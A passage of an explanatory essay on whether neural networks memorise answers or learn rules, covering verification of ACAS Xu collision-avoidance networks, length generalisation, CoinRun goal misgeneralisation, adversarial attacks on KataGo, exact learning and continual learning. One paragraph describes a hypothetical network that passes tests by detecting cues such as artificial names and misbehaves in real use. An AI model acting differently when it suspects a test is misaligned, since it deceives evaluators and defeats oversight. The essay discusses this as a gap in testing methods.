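Running a network on every entry settles how it behaves at the grid points. But the table has only 39 values for each of its two angles, so neighbouring values are on average more than 9 degrees apart, and the network can change its advisory in between. Let *x* be the position between two neighbouring grid points, at 0 and 1, and let *f*(*x*) be the score for "clear of conflict" minus the best score for a turn. Three middle units are enough to produce

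*f*(*x*) = −1 + 8 max(0, *x* − 0.25) − 16 max(0, *x* − 0.5) + 8 max(0, *x* − 0.75).

At both grid points *f* is −1, so the network correctly advises a turn. Halfway between them *f* is +1, and the network reports no conflict. The table-based system would advise a turn throughout, because it uses the nearest grid point.

Reluplex, an algorithm that Katz and colleagues published in 2017, can rule out such a gap. Each middle unit in these networks either passes on its input or outputs 0, and once we fix which units do which, the network is a set of linear equations. Reluplex searches a given region for an input that breaks a given requirement, for example that the network must always issue an alert when another aircraft is nearby. If the search finishes without finding one, the region contains none, on the grid or off it. Each network in the widely used set has 300 middle units, so there are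 up to 2^300 combinations of units that pass on their input and units that output 0, and the algorithm has to avoid trying most of them separately.

Katz and colleagues proposed ten requirements, but their verification did not cover all 45 networks. Boniol and colleagues later tested the requirements on the tables and found that four of them fail in at least one table. Proving that a network meets one of those four therefore does not show that it matches its specification.

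Each requirement also concerns a single advisory, while a collision results from a series of them. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) pointed out that nobody had proved that the 45 networks always prevent collisions. Bak and Tran (2022) then concluded in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* that they do not. They rounded the quantities that describe an encounter to a limited set of values and worked backwards from unsafe situations to the encounters that could lead to them. They favoured the networks by assuming perfect sensors, instant obedience to every advisory and an intruder that only flies straight.

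Simulations can't exclude such cases, because the average rate of near collisions can be low even if particular encounters go wrong every time. In 10 million simulated encounters, the final set of 45 networks from Julian and colleagues had 1.451 near collisions per ten thousand, slightly fewer than the table's 1.472.

One remedy is to keep the network but store the table's advisory wherever the network is known to be unreliable, which makes the system part network and part lookup table. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) studies this approach for open-source networks modelled on early prototypes of the system. Boniol and colleagues put the size of the combination at 65 megabytes or more, compared with 0.5 megabytes for the networks alone, which only approximate the table. Their alternative merges identical parts of each table and takes 1.8 to 2.8 megabytes. They checked every entry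 and confirmed that it reproduces the table's advisories exactly. It doesn't store each answer separately, but it also contains no rule for avoiding collisions, and like the table, it covers only the grid points.

### Rounding errors

Many verifiers analyze a network as if its arithmetic were exact, but computers round. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 gives 100,000,000, because the available numbers of that size are 8 apart. As a result, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. The order of additions can differ between machines, and *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) argues that a verifier's result can therefore be correct for the exact network and wrong for the one people run. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) gives the example of softsign, a function that some networks apply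 to the values of their units. In exact arithmetic its output never falls as its input rises, but in 32-bit arithmetic it sometimes does.

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that floating-point error can invalidate a verifier's guarantee in practice. They found small changes to certain inputs that altered a trained network's answers, although a verifier had certified that such changes would not. Gross and colleagues treat the numbers as exact in their proofs, which leaves a similar gap, but they expect existing methods to close it.

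Running a network on every input shows what it will output in use, as long as the check uses the same program and hardware that its users will use. This is easy when the inputs are 25 sums. A small ACAS Xu network that reads five 32-bit numbers also has a finite number of inputs, but there are up to 2^160 of them, or about 10^48, which is too many to run.

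## Tests on inputs and tasks outside the training set

Two networks that agree on every training input can still differ on other inputs. For addition modulo 5, a network that subtracts 5 from any sum of 5 or more agrees on all 25 pairs with a network that divides the sum by 5 and keeps the remainder. If someone extends both to add three numbers, the first outputs 7 for 4, 4 and 4 because it subtracts 5 only once, while the second outputs 2.

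When a network has been trained on every possible input, researchers can test it outside the training set only by changing the task. They have tried longer inputs, new symbols for the same inputs, and new questions about those inputs.

### Was there a right way to continue?

One objection is that the output 7 is not an error, because the training data never determined the correct output for inputs outside the list. The 25 pairs fit the first network's continuation as well as the one the designer intended, just as a person's past sums fit quus as well as plus.

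The objection is correct that the training data don't determine the answers for longer inputs, but the designer's rule does, and anyone who relies on the network for longer sums will get wrong answers. This failure doesn't show that the network stored its answers, since it may have followed a different rule. The objection is weaker when training includes inputs of several lengths, because the data then include examples of how the rule carries over from one length to the next.

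A test that uses new symbols has a right answer only if the input explains them. If the input includes a dictionary, the dictionary and the old rule together determine the answer, so the objection fails.

The objection is correct for a new task taught with a few examples, because many continuations fit the examples equally well. A fair test can check whether the network treats two inputs alike when they are equivalent under the intended rule, but it can't mark the network against just one continuation.

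### Longer numbers

In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-3 on multiplications just outside a nearly complete table. They listed every multiplication up to a certain size, such as three digits by three, and fine-tuned the model (trained it further) on about 1.8 million pairs, leaving out 10% for validation and 10% for testing. The model was nearly perfect on new pairs of the sizes it had trained on, but its accuracy fell sharply on larger ones. Training it to write out each step of long multiplication didn't prevent this drop.

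The researchers also checked whether the model would learn the rule late in training, as in grokking. They continued training for 420,000 steps, or about 60 passes through the data, at a cost of $50,000, but accuracy on larger numbers did not improve.

The results suggest that the model matched patterns from its training instead of multiplying. The partial calculations in problems it got right were more common in the training data than those in problems it got wrong. Some parts of an answer also don't require the whole procedure. The last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the two numbers, and the first digit depends mostly on their first digits. In one setting, 82.3% of the correct answers to four-digit by two-digit problems followed written steps that contained at least one mistake, so the model didn't get those answers by carrying out the steps correctly.

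Dziri and colleagues' second explanation is that small errors accumulate. If each step is right 99% of the time and the errors are independent, the chance of getting *n* steps right is 0.99^*n*. Long multiplication of two three-digit numbers takes 9 digit products, so the chance of getting them all right is 91%. For two five-digit numbers it takes 25, and the chance falls to 78%. A network could therefore have the right rule and still fail on long inputs. But accumulated errors would lower accuracy gradually, regardless of where the training data end, so they do not explain near-perfect scores up to that point and a sharp fall after it.

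These results no longer show what the best systems can do. In 2023 GPT-4 got 59% of three-digit by three-digit multiplications right without special training. Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) report in *Close enough?* that commercial models have since improved and often use a calculator or other tool for larger numbers. Working without tools is still difficult. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) reports that models did poorly at multiplication unless they could reason at length, and that those that did well used 5,000 to 30,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) per calculation.

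Bolton and colleagues tested five small open models on 16,991 multiplications, which the models had to answer immediately, and they got between 25% and 61% right. The set includes every pair of numbers with up to two digits, though some pairs appear in only one order. One model, Qwen3.5-2B, got a third of these wrong. When it got the tens digit wrong, the digit it gave had the same parity as the correct one 92.7% of the time, compared with about 44% by chance.

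Missing entries in a lookup table would not explain this pattern. The model seems to track parity more reliably than the exact digit, which would fit the account that language models represent numbers on circles that repeat every 2, 5 and 10. The effect was weaker in two of the other models and absent in the remaining two, so it does not hold for language models in general.

The failure on longer numbers is not inevitable either. *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (2025) examined a model that had learned to multiply through a special training method, and found that it combined digits from distant positions, as multiplication requires. The paper attributes the failure to the standard training method, which does not encourage models to combine digits this way.

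### One step that works at any length

Wei (2026), in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, trained six kinds of small network on the same task. All six learned it perfectly, but only one could multiply longer numbers.

The networks work in binary, where every digit is 0 or 1. Each digit of one number is multiplied by each digit of the other, and the results fill a grid. The contents of the grid then slide diagonally, one cell per step, into a column with one cell for each place value. Whenever a cell in that column holds 2 or more, it keeps the remainder after division by 2 and passes the carry to the next cell. For 3 × 3, or 11 × 11 in binary, the column changes like this:

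| Step | Ones | Twos | Fours | Eights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The last row is one 1 and one 8, which makes 9.

The six networks were trained only to predict the next state of the grid from the current one, using numbers two to six binary digits long. All six predicted every step correctly. Wei then fed each network's output back into it until it reached an answer. One network, a cellular automaton with 321 parameters, got every test right on numbers of up to 4,096 digits. The accuracy of the other five, which included transformers, fell to zero on numbers longer than those in training.

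The automaton updates each cell from that cell and its immediate neighbours. Under the rule above, a cell in the column never holds more than 3, however long the numbers are. Its next value depends on its own value, the value of the cell before it and the digit sliding in, which makes at most 4 × 4 × 2 = 32 cases. Short multiplications can include most or all of these cases. Longer numbers need more cells and steps, but they give a network that reads only neighbouring cells almost no new inputs. A transformer reads the whole grid at once, so every larger grid is a new input for it.

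The successful network could therefore have stored those 32 cases in a small table, like the one in Levesque's Book B. Passing a length test shows that a network doesn't store whole answers, but it may still look up each step. Wei also supplied much of the rule in advance, by arranging the digits in a grid, training on single steps and giving the network a signal for whether a value is odd or even. For the longest numbers, the 100% result comes from only 50 random pairs per length. A network that failed on 5% of pairs would have about an 8% chance of getting all 50 right.

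### Familiar sums in unfamiliar symbols

*Semantic Deception* (2025) replaces the symbols instead of making the numbers longer. Each prompt gives a dictionary of new symbols for the ten digits and the operators, followed by an addition written in those symbols, which the model has to translate and solve. The same five additions, of three- to five-digit numbers, appear under every dictionary, so a difference in accuracy between dictionaries cannot come from the sums. The researchers expected models to do worse when the new symbols already had strong meanings. The paper's subtitle, *When Reasoning Models Can't Compute an Addition*, indicates that models failed at the task.

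A wrong answer could come from either step, and asking for the translation alone would show which one failed. If a model can translate and add ordinary digits correctly when tested on each separately, but fails when it must do both, the problem is combining them.

A system can answer correctly when its symbols are renamed and still rely on a lookup table. Suppose someone puts a translation program in front of the storing network for addition modulo 5. Five symbols can be assigned to the numbers 0 to 4 in 120 ways, so the combined system accepts 3,000 inputs instead of 25. It answers all of them correctly but still looks up every sum. Renaming symbols tests only whether the answers depend on particular symbols.

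### Retraining on a few new answers

The third kind of test needs no new inputs, so it works even when training has covered every possible input. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) retrain a model on a small set of made-up answers and examine how it extends them to other inputs. Davies's revision condition is based on the same idea, that changing one answer should change the related ones.

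For addition modulo 5, the researcher could give each of the five possible sums a random label, 0 or 1. Suppose a sum of 3 gets the label 1. The researcher then retrains the network on the new labels for a few pairs, including (1, 2). If the network groups pairs by their sum, it should now give (4, 4) the label 1, because 4 + 4 is also 3 modulo 5. The original training included both pairs, but the retraining included only (1, 2).

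Vafa and colleagues call whatever the intended rule depends on the state. Here the state is the sum modulo 5. They repeat the retraining with many random sets of labels and take two measurements on inputs left out of it:

- how often two inputs with the same state get the same new answer
- how often two inputs with different states get different new answers

Both measures are necessary. If the storing network is given a new output whose weights all start at 0, retraining changes only the weights of the pairs used in retraining, and every other pair still produces 0. Those other pairs always agree when their sums are the same, which is a perfect result on the first measure, but they also agree when their sums are different.

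The result also depends on where the new output is attached. If it reads the network's old answer instead of the middle units, the storing network passes both tests, because its stored answers already sort the pairs by sum. The test is therefore more informative when the state is not the answer the network originally learned to give.

In one such case, models trained on the moves of 20 million games of Othello and learned to predict the next move. The state is the position of all the pieces. In a simpler task, the state is a location on a line of five places, and the model's input contains only steps left, right or in place. The models' top predictions were legal about 90% of the time in Othello and always legal in the line task. The researchers compared trained transformers with transformers that learned the new labels from random starting weights. On both measures, a score of 1 is perfect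 and 0 is uninformative.

| Task | Transformer | Same state, same answer | Different state, different answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five places on a line | Random start | 0.27 | 0.74 |
| Five places on a line | Trained on the task | 0.48 | 0.68 |
| Othello | Random start | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Othello | Trained on the task | 0.70 | 0.62 |

Training on Othello did not make the transformer more likely to extend new answers according to the board, and it worsened the result on the second measure. Other types of network did better on the line, where one scored 0.78 and 0.92, but none did well on Othello.

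When the models confused two different boards, the boards tended to allow the same next moves. Even when a model trained to draw the board made mistakes, its board often had the same legal moves as the real one. The models had apparently kept only the information about the position that they needed to predict moves. This differs from both storing a list of games and learning the rule the researchers had in mind. Models that scored better in the test were also better at learning new tasks that depend on the board, such as determining which side has more pieces.

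In their best-known experiment, the researchers trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict orbits in simulated solar systems. It did so almost perfectly, even for systems outside its training data. They then retrained it to output the force on each planet, which Newton's law gives as proportional to the product of the planet's and star's masses divided by the square of the distance between them. Its force predictions were poor. The researchers searched for the formula that best described these predictions in each of five samples of solar systems, and found a different, meaningless formula each time. A model that was given the masses, positions and velocities as inputs recovered Newton's law in every sample.

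The transformer predicted new orbits, so this result does not show that it memorised orbits. In the simulation the planets don't affect one another, so each follows an ellipse, and a network could predict its path from the geometry without representing any force. The force also depends on the planet's own mass, which hardly affects the orbit of a light planet, so the data may have lacked some of the information needed to work out the force.

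Vafa and colleagues say they test a learning algorithm rather than a fixed model. As in any test that retrains the model, some of the result comes from the retraining method, so the comparison with a randomly initialized network matters.

### The coin that was always on the right

The researchers in these experiments knew that they were leaving something out. In the video game CoinRun, by contrast, the training levels seemed varied enough, even though the goal, a coin, is always at the far right. A character starts at the left end of a level, avoids monsters and pits, and earns a reward for reaching the coin. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced the game to study generalisation, and a program can generate as many different levels as anyone wants.

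*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) trained an agent, a network that chooses the character's moves, on these levels and then put the coin in random places. The agent still avoided the obstacles, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. A replication, *CoinRun* (2023), found that the coin mattered little. The agent collected it in 59.13% of levels, while an agent that ignored the coin would have run into it in 55.50%.

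"Get the coin" and "run to the right" earn the same reward on every training level, so adding more such levels can't distinguish them. The agent might also have learned to run to the wall behind the coin. Langosco and colleagues tested this with an end wall that the character could pass through, and the agent kept going in all 114 cases where it reached the wall. Training also produced a second network, the critic, which estimates the remaining reward. Its estimates were highest just before the wall and hardly changed when the coin was removed. The two networks were trained together on the same levels but generalized differently, and neither relied on the coin.

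The objection about unspecified continuations has little force in practice here, since the designers rewarded the coin and wanted the agent to collect it. It applies better to another of their experiments, in which they trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. The agent went for the gem 89% of the time, but neither choice was a mistake, because nothing in training had shown whether colour or shape mattered.

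When the coin was in a random place in just 2% of the training levels, the agent became much more likely to go after it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that placing coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level was enough for an agent to find them everywhere. The added levels helped because the two rules lead to different actions in them, so thousands more levels with the coin on the right would not have had the same effect. In a maze where the agent had to find a piece of cheese, however, Langosco and colleagues had to vary the cheese's position over quite a large area before the agent stopped relying on location.

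An unintended rule causes harm only when it gives a wrong output on some input. If the coin were at the right end of every level the CoinRun agent would ever play, running right would be a good rule. The agent failed because its training set had no levels with the coin elsewhere, and the large number of levels made this gap easy to miss.

### Go positions that good players avoid

KataGo, a much stronger system, had a gap of this kind too. It plays the board game Go better than any human and learned mainly by playing against itself. The board has 361 points, each empty, black or white, so there are up to 3^361 (about 10^172) arrangements. Self-play reaches only a tiny fraction of them, mostly those that arise when both sides play as KataGo does.

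Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained opponents specifically to beat the Go program KataGo. These opponents won more than 97% of their games against KataGo at superhuman settings by leading it into serious blunders rather than by playing Go well. Human experts learned the method and used it without a computer's help, and it also worked against other superhuman programs.

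*Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) tested three defenses. The first added those positions to the training data. The second repeatedly trained an attacker to find new weaknesses and the defender to resist them. The third replaced KataGo's type of network with a transformer, in case the network's design was at fault. Some of the defended programs resisted the original attack, but none withstood newly trained attackers.

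KataGo's failures don't show that it had stored its moves. A table of all Go positions would not fit in any computer, and the program plays well in countless positions it was never trained on. What it learned applies across positions but differs from the rules of good play in some that ordinary opponents seldom reach. A person could see what was missing from the CoinRun training and add it, whereas each addition to KataGo's training fixed one weakness and left others that nobody had identified.

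Test scenarios also leave a gap if the model can tell a test from real use. Suppose the network for addition modulo 5 receives, along with each pair, a sign of whether it is being tested. It then has 50 possible inputs, and a tester who tries every pair covers only the 25 marked as tests. A network that adds correctly in tests and outputs 0 in real use passes all 25. For a language model, the sign could be anything that differs between tests and real use, such as an artificial-sounding name or a missing file. Adding more scenarios doesn't close the gap if they all share that sign.

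### Demanding correctness on every input

*Beyond Statistical Learning*, a paper by four researchers at Google DeepMind, argues that developers should expect such gaps when they aim for a low average error. For tasks with definite rules, such as arithmetic and logic, the paper proposes exact learning, which means judging a system by the input it handles worst.

The paper's main example compares two numbers of *m* binary digits. One rule outputs 1 if the first number is greater than or equal to the second, and the other outputs 1 only if the first is strictly greater. The rules differ only when the numbers are equal. For *m* = 3, they disagree on 8 of the 64 pairs. For *m* = 32, they disagree on one pair in 4.3 billion, so no ordinary test would reveal which rule a network had learned.

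Suppose two rules for pairs of *m*-bit numbers differ only when the two numbers are equal, and a learner receives *n* random pairs with the correct outputs. The chance that at least one pair contains equal numbers is at most *n*/2^*m*, which is less than one half if *n* is below 2^(*m* − 1). Without an equal pair, the data are identical under both rules, so the learner can only guess, and for at least one of the rules it will guess wrong at least half the time. Its overall chance of failure for that rule is therefore at least one in four. With 32-bit numbers, this holds for any training set of up to about 2.1 billion pairs.

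Any pair, including the equal ones, could have appeared in that training set, but being able to draw every input doesn't guarantee that the set contains them all.

Tupper and Shahriari's symmetry argument applies here too. Swapping the two numbers and also swapping the outputs 0 and 1 turns "greater than or equal to" into "strictly greater", so nothing built into a standard network favours one rule over the other.

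Choosing the examples helps far more than adding random ones. For one simple type of learner, the paper proves that a suitable set of 130 examples can teach either rule for 32-digit numbers. But whoever chooses them must already know the rule and how the learner works, and the same examples would probably not be enough for a neural network. Teaching the intermediate steps also helps. When the researchers trained a model on logic puzzles with each deduction written out, it solved all the test puzzles of the same kind and 99.9% of those generated another way, which is very good on average but not exact.

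One objection the paper discusses is that ordinary methods may remove the remaining mistakes without any change of goal. The progress of commercial models at arithmetic since 2023 gives this some support. The researchers reply that even very rare errors are unacceptable where one could be catastrophic. Another objection is that a conventional program could do the deduction, as when models use a calculator. But a learned system must still translate the question into the program's language, and one system cited in the paper did so correctly for 76% of familiar problems and 46% of unfamiliar ones.

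Confirming that anyone has reached the goal is also hard. There are 2^64 pairs of 32-digit binary numbers, and a computer that checked a billion pairs a second would need almost 600 years to check them all. The researchers acknowledge this and suggest formal proofs and deliberate searches for failures, but the Go experiments show that such searches can keep finding failures for a long time.

The worst-case standard is also little help to developers while they are improving a network. If each answer is simply right or wrong, a network that fails on one pair in 10^19 scores the same as one that fails on all of them. Developers would still need averages, or counts of known failures, to tell whether a change had helped. The standard applies only where someone can define the right answer for every input, which the researchers acknowledge is impossible for tasks like recognising images.

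Nor does exact learning require the intended rule, since the storing network for the 25 sums also meets the standard.

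## Fixed networks and systems that go on learning

Developers usually stop changing a network's weights before they release it, which makes it a fixed network. *Teaching AI to learn*, an article in the online AI publication Transformer, notes that telling a language model it did well in a chat has no effect on its weights. If the weights and the random choices are both fixed, the same input always gives the same output, so in principle someone could list every input with its output and use the list instead of the network. Some people conclude from this that a fixed network is only a lookup table.

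This is equally true of any deterministic program. A pocket calculator gives the same answer to 36 + 59 every time, just as the adding network gives the same answer every time to any one of its 25 pairs. The argument shows that a fixed network computes a function, but not how. For a language model, the list is also as impractical as the one in Block's conversation machine.

By this argument, even a system that goes on learning would be a lookup table. Suppose a program starts from known weights and adjusts them in a fixed way after every example. Its next answer depends on everything it has received so far, but the same history always leads to the same answer, so someone could list every history with the answer that follows it.

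### Learning from examples in the input

A fixed network can also contain a procedure for learning from examples in its input. A program might receive one worked example and one question, such as "1 becomes 3; what does 2 become?" The unstated rule adds the same amount to every number on the five-hour clock. The program subtracts 1 from 3 to find the amount, which is 2, and answers 4. If the example is "1 becomes 4", the same program, unchanged, answers 0 to the same question.

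When a network does this, researchers call it in-context learning. The network gets better at a task from examples in its input while its weights stay the same. But correct answers don't prove that a network works this way. The program above has only 125 possible inputs, so a lookup table with 125 entries would answer them all correctly without working out the amount.

### Recalling a known chain or estimating a new one

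In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) built a task that a network can solve either by recall or by learning from its input. The task uses Markov chains, which move between states with probabilities that depend only on the current state. With ten states, a chain is a 10-by-10 table of probabilities. The researchers drew a set of these tables at random and trained small two-layer transformers to predict the next state in sequences the chains produced. They repeated this with different numbers of chains.

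A network can recall, by identifying the chain from the sequence and applying the probabilities it has stored for that chain, or it can estimate the probabilities by counting within the sequence so far. Either method can use counts of single states or of pairs of neighbouring states, so the researchers compared each network with four reference predictors.

A smaller case shows how they differ. Suppose there are three states, A, B and C, and training used two chains, P and Q. In both chains, B and C always lead back to A. From A, P goes to B 60% of the time and to C 40%, while Q goes to B 10% of the time and to C 90%. The sequence so far is A B A B A C A.

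| Predictor | How it works | Chance it gives B next |
|---|---|---|
| Estimates from single states | B is two of the seven states so far | 29% |
| Estimates from pairs | B followed A two times out of three | 67% |
| Recalls, using single states | The mix of Bs and Cs makes P 16 times as likely as Q | 57% |
| Recalls, using pairs | The steps from A make P 16 times as likely as Q | 57% |

The two recalling predictors agree here only because B and C always lead back to A, so the order of the states adds no information. In general, pairs are more informative.

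Suppose the sequence comes from a new chain that goes from A to B 95% of the time. The recalling predictors will never put the chance of B after A above 60%, however long the sequence gets, because neither stored chain has a higher figure. The predictor that counts pairs will approach 95%. On a chain from training, though, recall works better, because identifying a known chain takes fewer observations than estimating all its probabilities.

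A recalling network can do well on sequences it has never seen, provided they come from a training chain, because recall in this sense does not mean storing whole sequences. Testing only on new sequences from the training chains would therefore not reveal the difference, so Gibson and colleagues also tested the networks on new chains.

All the networks began by estimating from single states. What they did next depended on the number of chains in training:

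| Number of training chains | What the network does after that |
|---|---|
| Fewer than about 94 | Moves to recall and fails on new chains |
| About 94 to 7,000 | Estimates from pairs, then moves to recall if training goes on long enough |
| More than about 7,000 | Estimates from pairs and continues to do so |

The figure of 7,000 is extrapolated from measurements of how long networks took to start recalling after they had begun to estimate from pairs. This time grew roughly as 1/(7,000 − *K*)², where *K* is the number of chains, so it would be about 12 times as long with 6,000 chains as with 3,500. A second method, based on the share of chains that a network had memorised, gave a limit of about 5,000.

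In the middle range, the network first learns a method that works on new chains and later replaces it with stored answers, which is the reverse of grokking. This happens because recall gives a lower error on the training chains, so the network has improved for someone who will only ever use those chains.

### How the two methods work inside the network

Gibson and colleagues traced both methods through the network's two layers. When the network estimates from pairs, the first layer records at each position in the sequence the state before it. The second layer finds the positions whose recorded state matches the current one and averages the states there. If the current state is A, this gives the share of times each state followed A.

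When the network recalls stored probabilities, its first layer also collects pairs, but its second layer averages information about all of them into one summary of the sequence. The last part of the network combines this summary with the current state to produce the probabilities. When the researchers copied the summary from a sequence of one chain into a sequence of another, the network's predictions followed the first chain.

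The swap shows that the summary controls the prediction, but not that the network recalls a stored chain. A summary could instead contain the estimated probabilities, and swapping it would have the same effect. In a simplified model, the researchers found that a network of this design can estimate the probabilities of new chains if it trains on enough chains and its summary is large enough. So they checked what they could read from the summaries in the recalling networks, and it was mostly which training chain was likely rather than the probabilities for each step.

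### Why the number of tasks matters

Earlier researchers had found that networks move sharply from memorising to in-context learning as their training tasks become more varied. In *Differential Learning Kinetics Govern the Transition from Memorization to Generalization*, Nguyen and Reddy (2024) proposed that this shift depends on which method the network learns faster, rather than on whether it runs out of room to store answers.

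The researchers gave each of *K* items a random label, +1 or −1. Every training input contained 100 items with their labels, followed by one of those items without its label. A network could recall the label from training or find the item in the list and copy its label. To test copying, the researchers used new items with new labels, which the network could not have stored. To test recall, they used an item from training but left it out of the list, so the network could not copy its label. With fewer than about 10,000 items, the networks recalled labels but failed to copy them. With more, they copied labels but failed to recall them.

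Their networks had enough capacity to memorise even more than 10,000 items, so lack of room could not explain the change. Memorising took longer the more items there were, with the time growing roughly as *K*^0.7. The time needed to learn copying did not depend on *K*, but it grew in proportion to the number of items in the list, *N*. Whichever method is ready first removes most of the error, which leaves little for training to improve by developing the other. The threshold is where the two times are equal:

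*K*^0.7 ∝ *N*, so *K* ∝ *N*^(1/0.7) = *N*^1.43.

Nguyen and Reddy varied the length of the list and measured an exponent of 1.41, so doubling the length raises the threshold by a factor of about 2.7. The race also explains why networks near the threshold differed even though they had trained on the same number of items. The time needed to learn copying depends heavily on the random starting weights, so some networks learned it soon and others never did.

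The later work on Markov chains found that both explanations are right, at different thresholds. The threshold at 94 chains is set by a race between memorising the chains and learning to estimate from pairs. Slowing down only the part of the network that estimates from pairs roughly doubled this threshold, and telling the network which chain it was seeing, which helps it memorise, raised it about tenfold. Neither change affected how much the network could store. The limit near 7,000 chains seems to come from a lack of storage capacity. In the simplified model, removing one layer from the part that turns the summary into probabilities lowered the corresponding limit by a factor of ten.

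Reddy worked on both papers, so the second is not an independent check of the first. The thresholds are also specific to these small networks and tasks, so we can't infer from them how many tasks a language model needs.

### Can a fixed network imitate a system that keeps learning?

*What are the real problems of continual learning?* defines continual learning as a system's ability to keep improving throughout its existence. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2026 that a fixed network cannot acquire this ability by imitating a system that has it.

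Byrnes's example is a program that learns to play the video game Breakout by trial and error, changing its own weights. Suppose a transformer trains on a record of the program's first million steps, from random play to good play, and its weights are then frozen. If both play another 10 million moves, the program may discover strategies that appear nowhere in the record. Byrnes predicts that the transformer will not, because it would have to reproduce the effect of millions of weight changes using only the temporary values it computes while reading its input. He grants that a network can imitate a few such changes this way, but holds that the only practical way to learn the result of millions of them is to carry them out.

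Byrnes gives a second example to show why a long input would not help. Suppose a language model trains on text that contains no linear algebra, and then receives several textbooks on the subject as input. He predicts that it could not extend the subject, because each concept depends on earlier ones. Understanding eigenvectors, for instance, requires understanding matrices and how to multiply them. Information in a transformer passes only from earlier layers to later ones, so the number of layers limits how many ideas can build on one another before the model produces its next token.

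One reply is that the model can write notes. Each token it writes becomes part of its input, so a model with 100 layers that writes 1,000 tokens can carry out up to 100,000 steps in sequence. Byrnes answers that the notes only give the model more text to read. Its weights haven't changed, so it has to make sense of the notes from scratch each time it reads them. His critics respond that a model could learn, through trial and error in training, to write explanations it can absorb quickly. They also point out that a transformer keeps many of the values it computed for earlier tokens, and that these can influence later processing much as changed weights would.

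This part of the dispute is open because nobody has run the linear algebra experiment. The Markov-chain networks don't settle it, because Byrnes's argument concerns ideas that have to be learned in order, and a network can estimate each of a chain's probabilities without knowing the others. Two layers are therefore enough for a fixed network to estimate the 90 independent probabilities of a ten-state chain it has never seen.

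Other critics cite experiments in which a transformer trained on records of another program's learning later improves at a task with its own weights frozen. Byrnes objects that the transformer may have copied the good strategy at the end of the records instead of learning how to improve. Similarly, a person who watches a friend take an hour to beat an opponent in a video game can then win in five minutes without having become a better learner. Byrnes suggests cutting off the records before the program stops improving. If the transformer then performs better than anything in the records, as the program itself would, it has learned more than the strategies they contain.

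*Metalearning Continual Learning Algorithms* (2023) describes a possible counterexample, a sequence-processing network that researchers trained to carry out continual learning itself. They tested it on small image datasets, and according to the paper, the method needs to work at a larger scale.

### Writing new information into the weights

Another response to Byrnes is to let some weights change. The main obstacle is that training a network on new material tends to overwrite what it learned before, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. A common way to limit this is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which adds a small set of trainable weights and freezes the original ones. Transformer compares these additions to sticky notes in a cookbook, which can change a recipe but could hardly turn the book into a motorcycle repair manual.

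Producing such an addition normally requires another training run. In Doc-to-LoRA, which Sakana AI released in February 2026, a second network has learned to predict the result of that training. It reads a document and generates the additional weights at once, so the language model can use the information without the document in its input.

Google researchers have gone further by designing models in which some weights change during use. Titans, from December 2024, has a small memory module that updates its weights when it receives surprising input, alongside a larger network that stays frozen. Nested Learning, from November 2025, combines weights that change quickly with others that change slowly. Its lead author, Ali Behrouz, told an investor that he doubted it would be enough for continual learning. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on the subject, told the publication Transformer that such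 models are probably just forgetting a little less.

Some weights change in each of these systems, so none of them refutes the claim that a fixed network cannot imitate a long period of learning. Byrnes says Doc-to-LoRA falls short of what he means by continual learning, but he accepts that a program that keeps updating a model's weights could qualify. The systems do weaken any conclusion that language models in general can never keep learning, since developers can let some of the weights change.

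### Agents that keep notes

Many AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out tasks, save notes about their work in a database and retrieve the relevant ones later. Xu, Dai and Zhang (2026), in *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory*, argue that such an agent is a "frozen novice". Its notes accumulate, but the model's weights stay the same from session to session, so without the notes the agent is no more capable than on its first day.

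They also argue that the agent needs far more examples than a system that learns the underlying rule. Suppose a field has *k* concepts, and each task combines two of them, so there are *M* = *k*(*k* − 1)/2 possible tasks. The agent has notes on *n* of them. At best, it gets all of those right and gets a share *a* of the others right by reasoning from its notes. Its overall accuracy is then at most

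*n*/*M* + (1 − *n*/*M*) × *a*.

With 100 concepts there are 4,950 tasks. If *a*, the agent's accuracy on tasks it has no notes on, is 60%, it needs notes on about 4,330 of them to reach 95% accuracy overall. A system that changes its weights and learns how concepts combine may need far fewer examples, depending on how complicated the rule is.

The conclusion depends heavily on *a*. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the fixed model needs no minimum number of notes if it can work out the rule from them well enough to get 95% of the new tasks right. They also assume that the system that goes on learning has a suitable method for learning the rule. They acknowledge that no experiment has shown the frozen-novice effect in a leading model with equal computing power for both approaches. The comparisons they cite have mixed results. In one, agents did better when they stored their reflections in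 weights, especially on new types of question. In others, retrieving documents worked better for new facts.

A note can also contain a rule instead of an answer. Suppose every answer to addition modulo 5 must now increase by 1, with 4 becoming 0. An agent could save 25 notes, each with one new answer, or a single note with the instruction to add 1. The single note changes all 25 answers together, as expected of a rule under Davies's revision condition. The model must already be able to apply the note, but it need not have been trained on this particular change.

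Whether an agent that keeps notes in a database is a fixed system depends on whether the system includes the database. The model alone is fixed, but the two together are not, because the database changes. The agent can therefore answer the same question differently a week later.

### When the task itself changes

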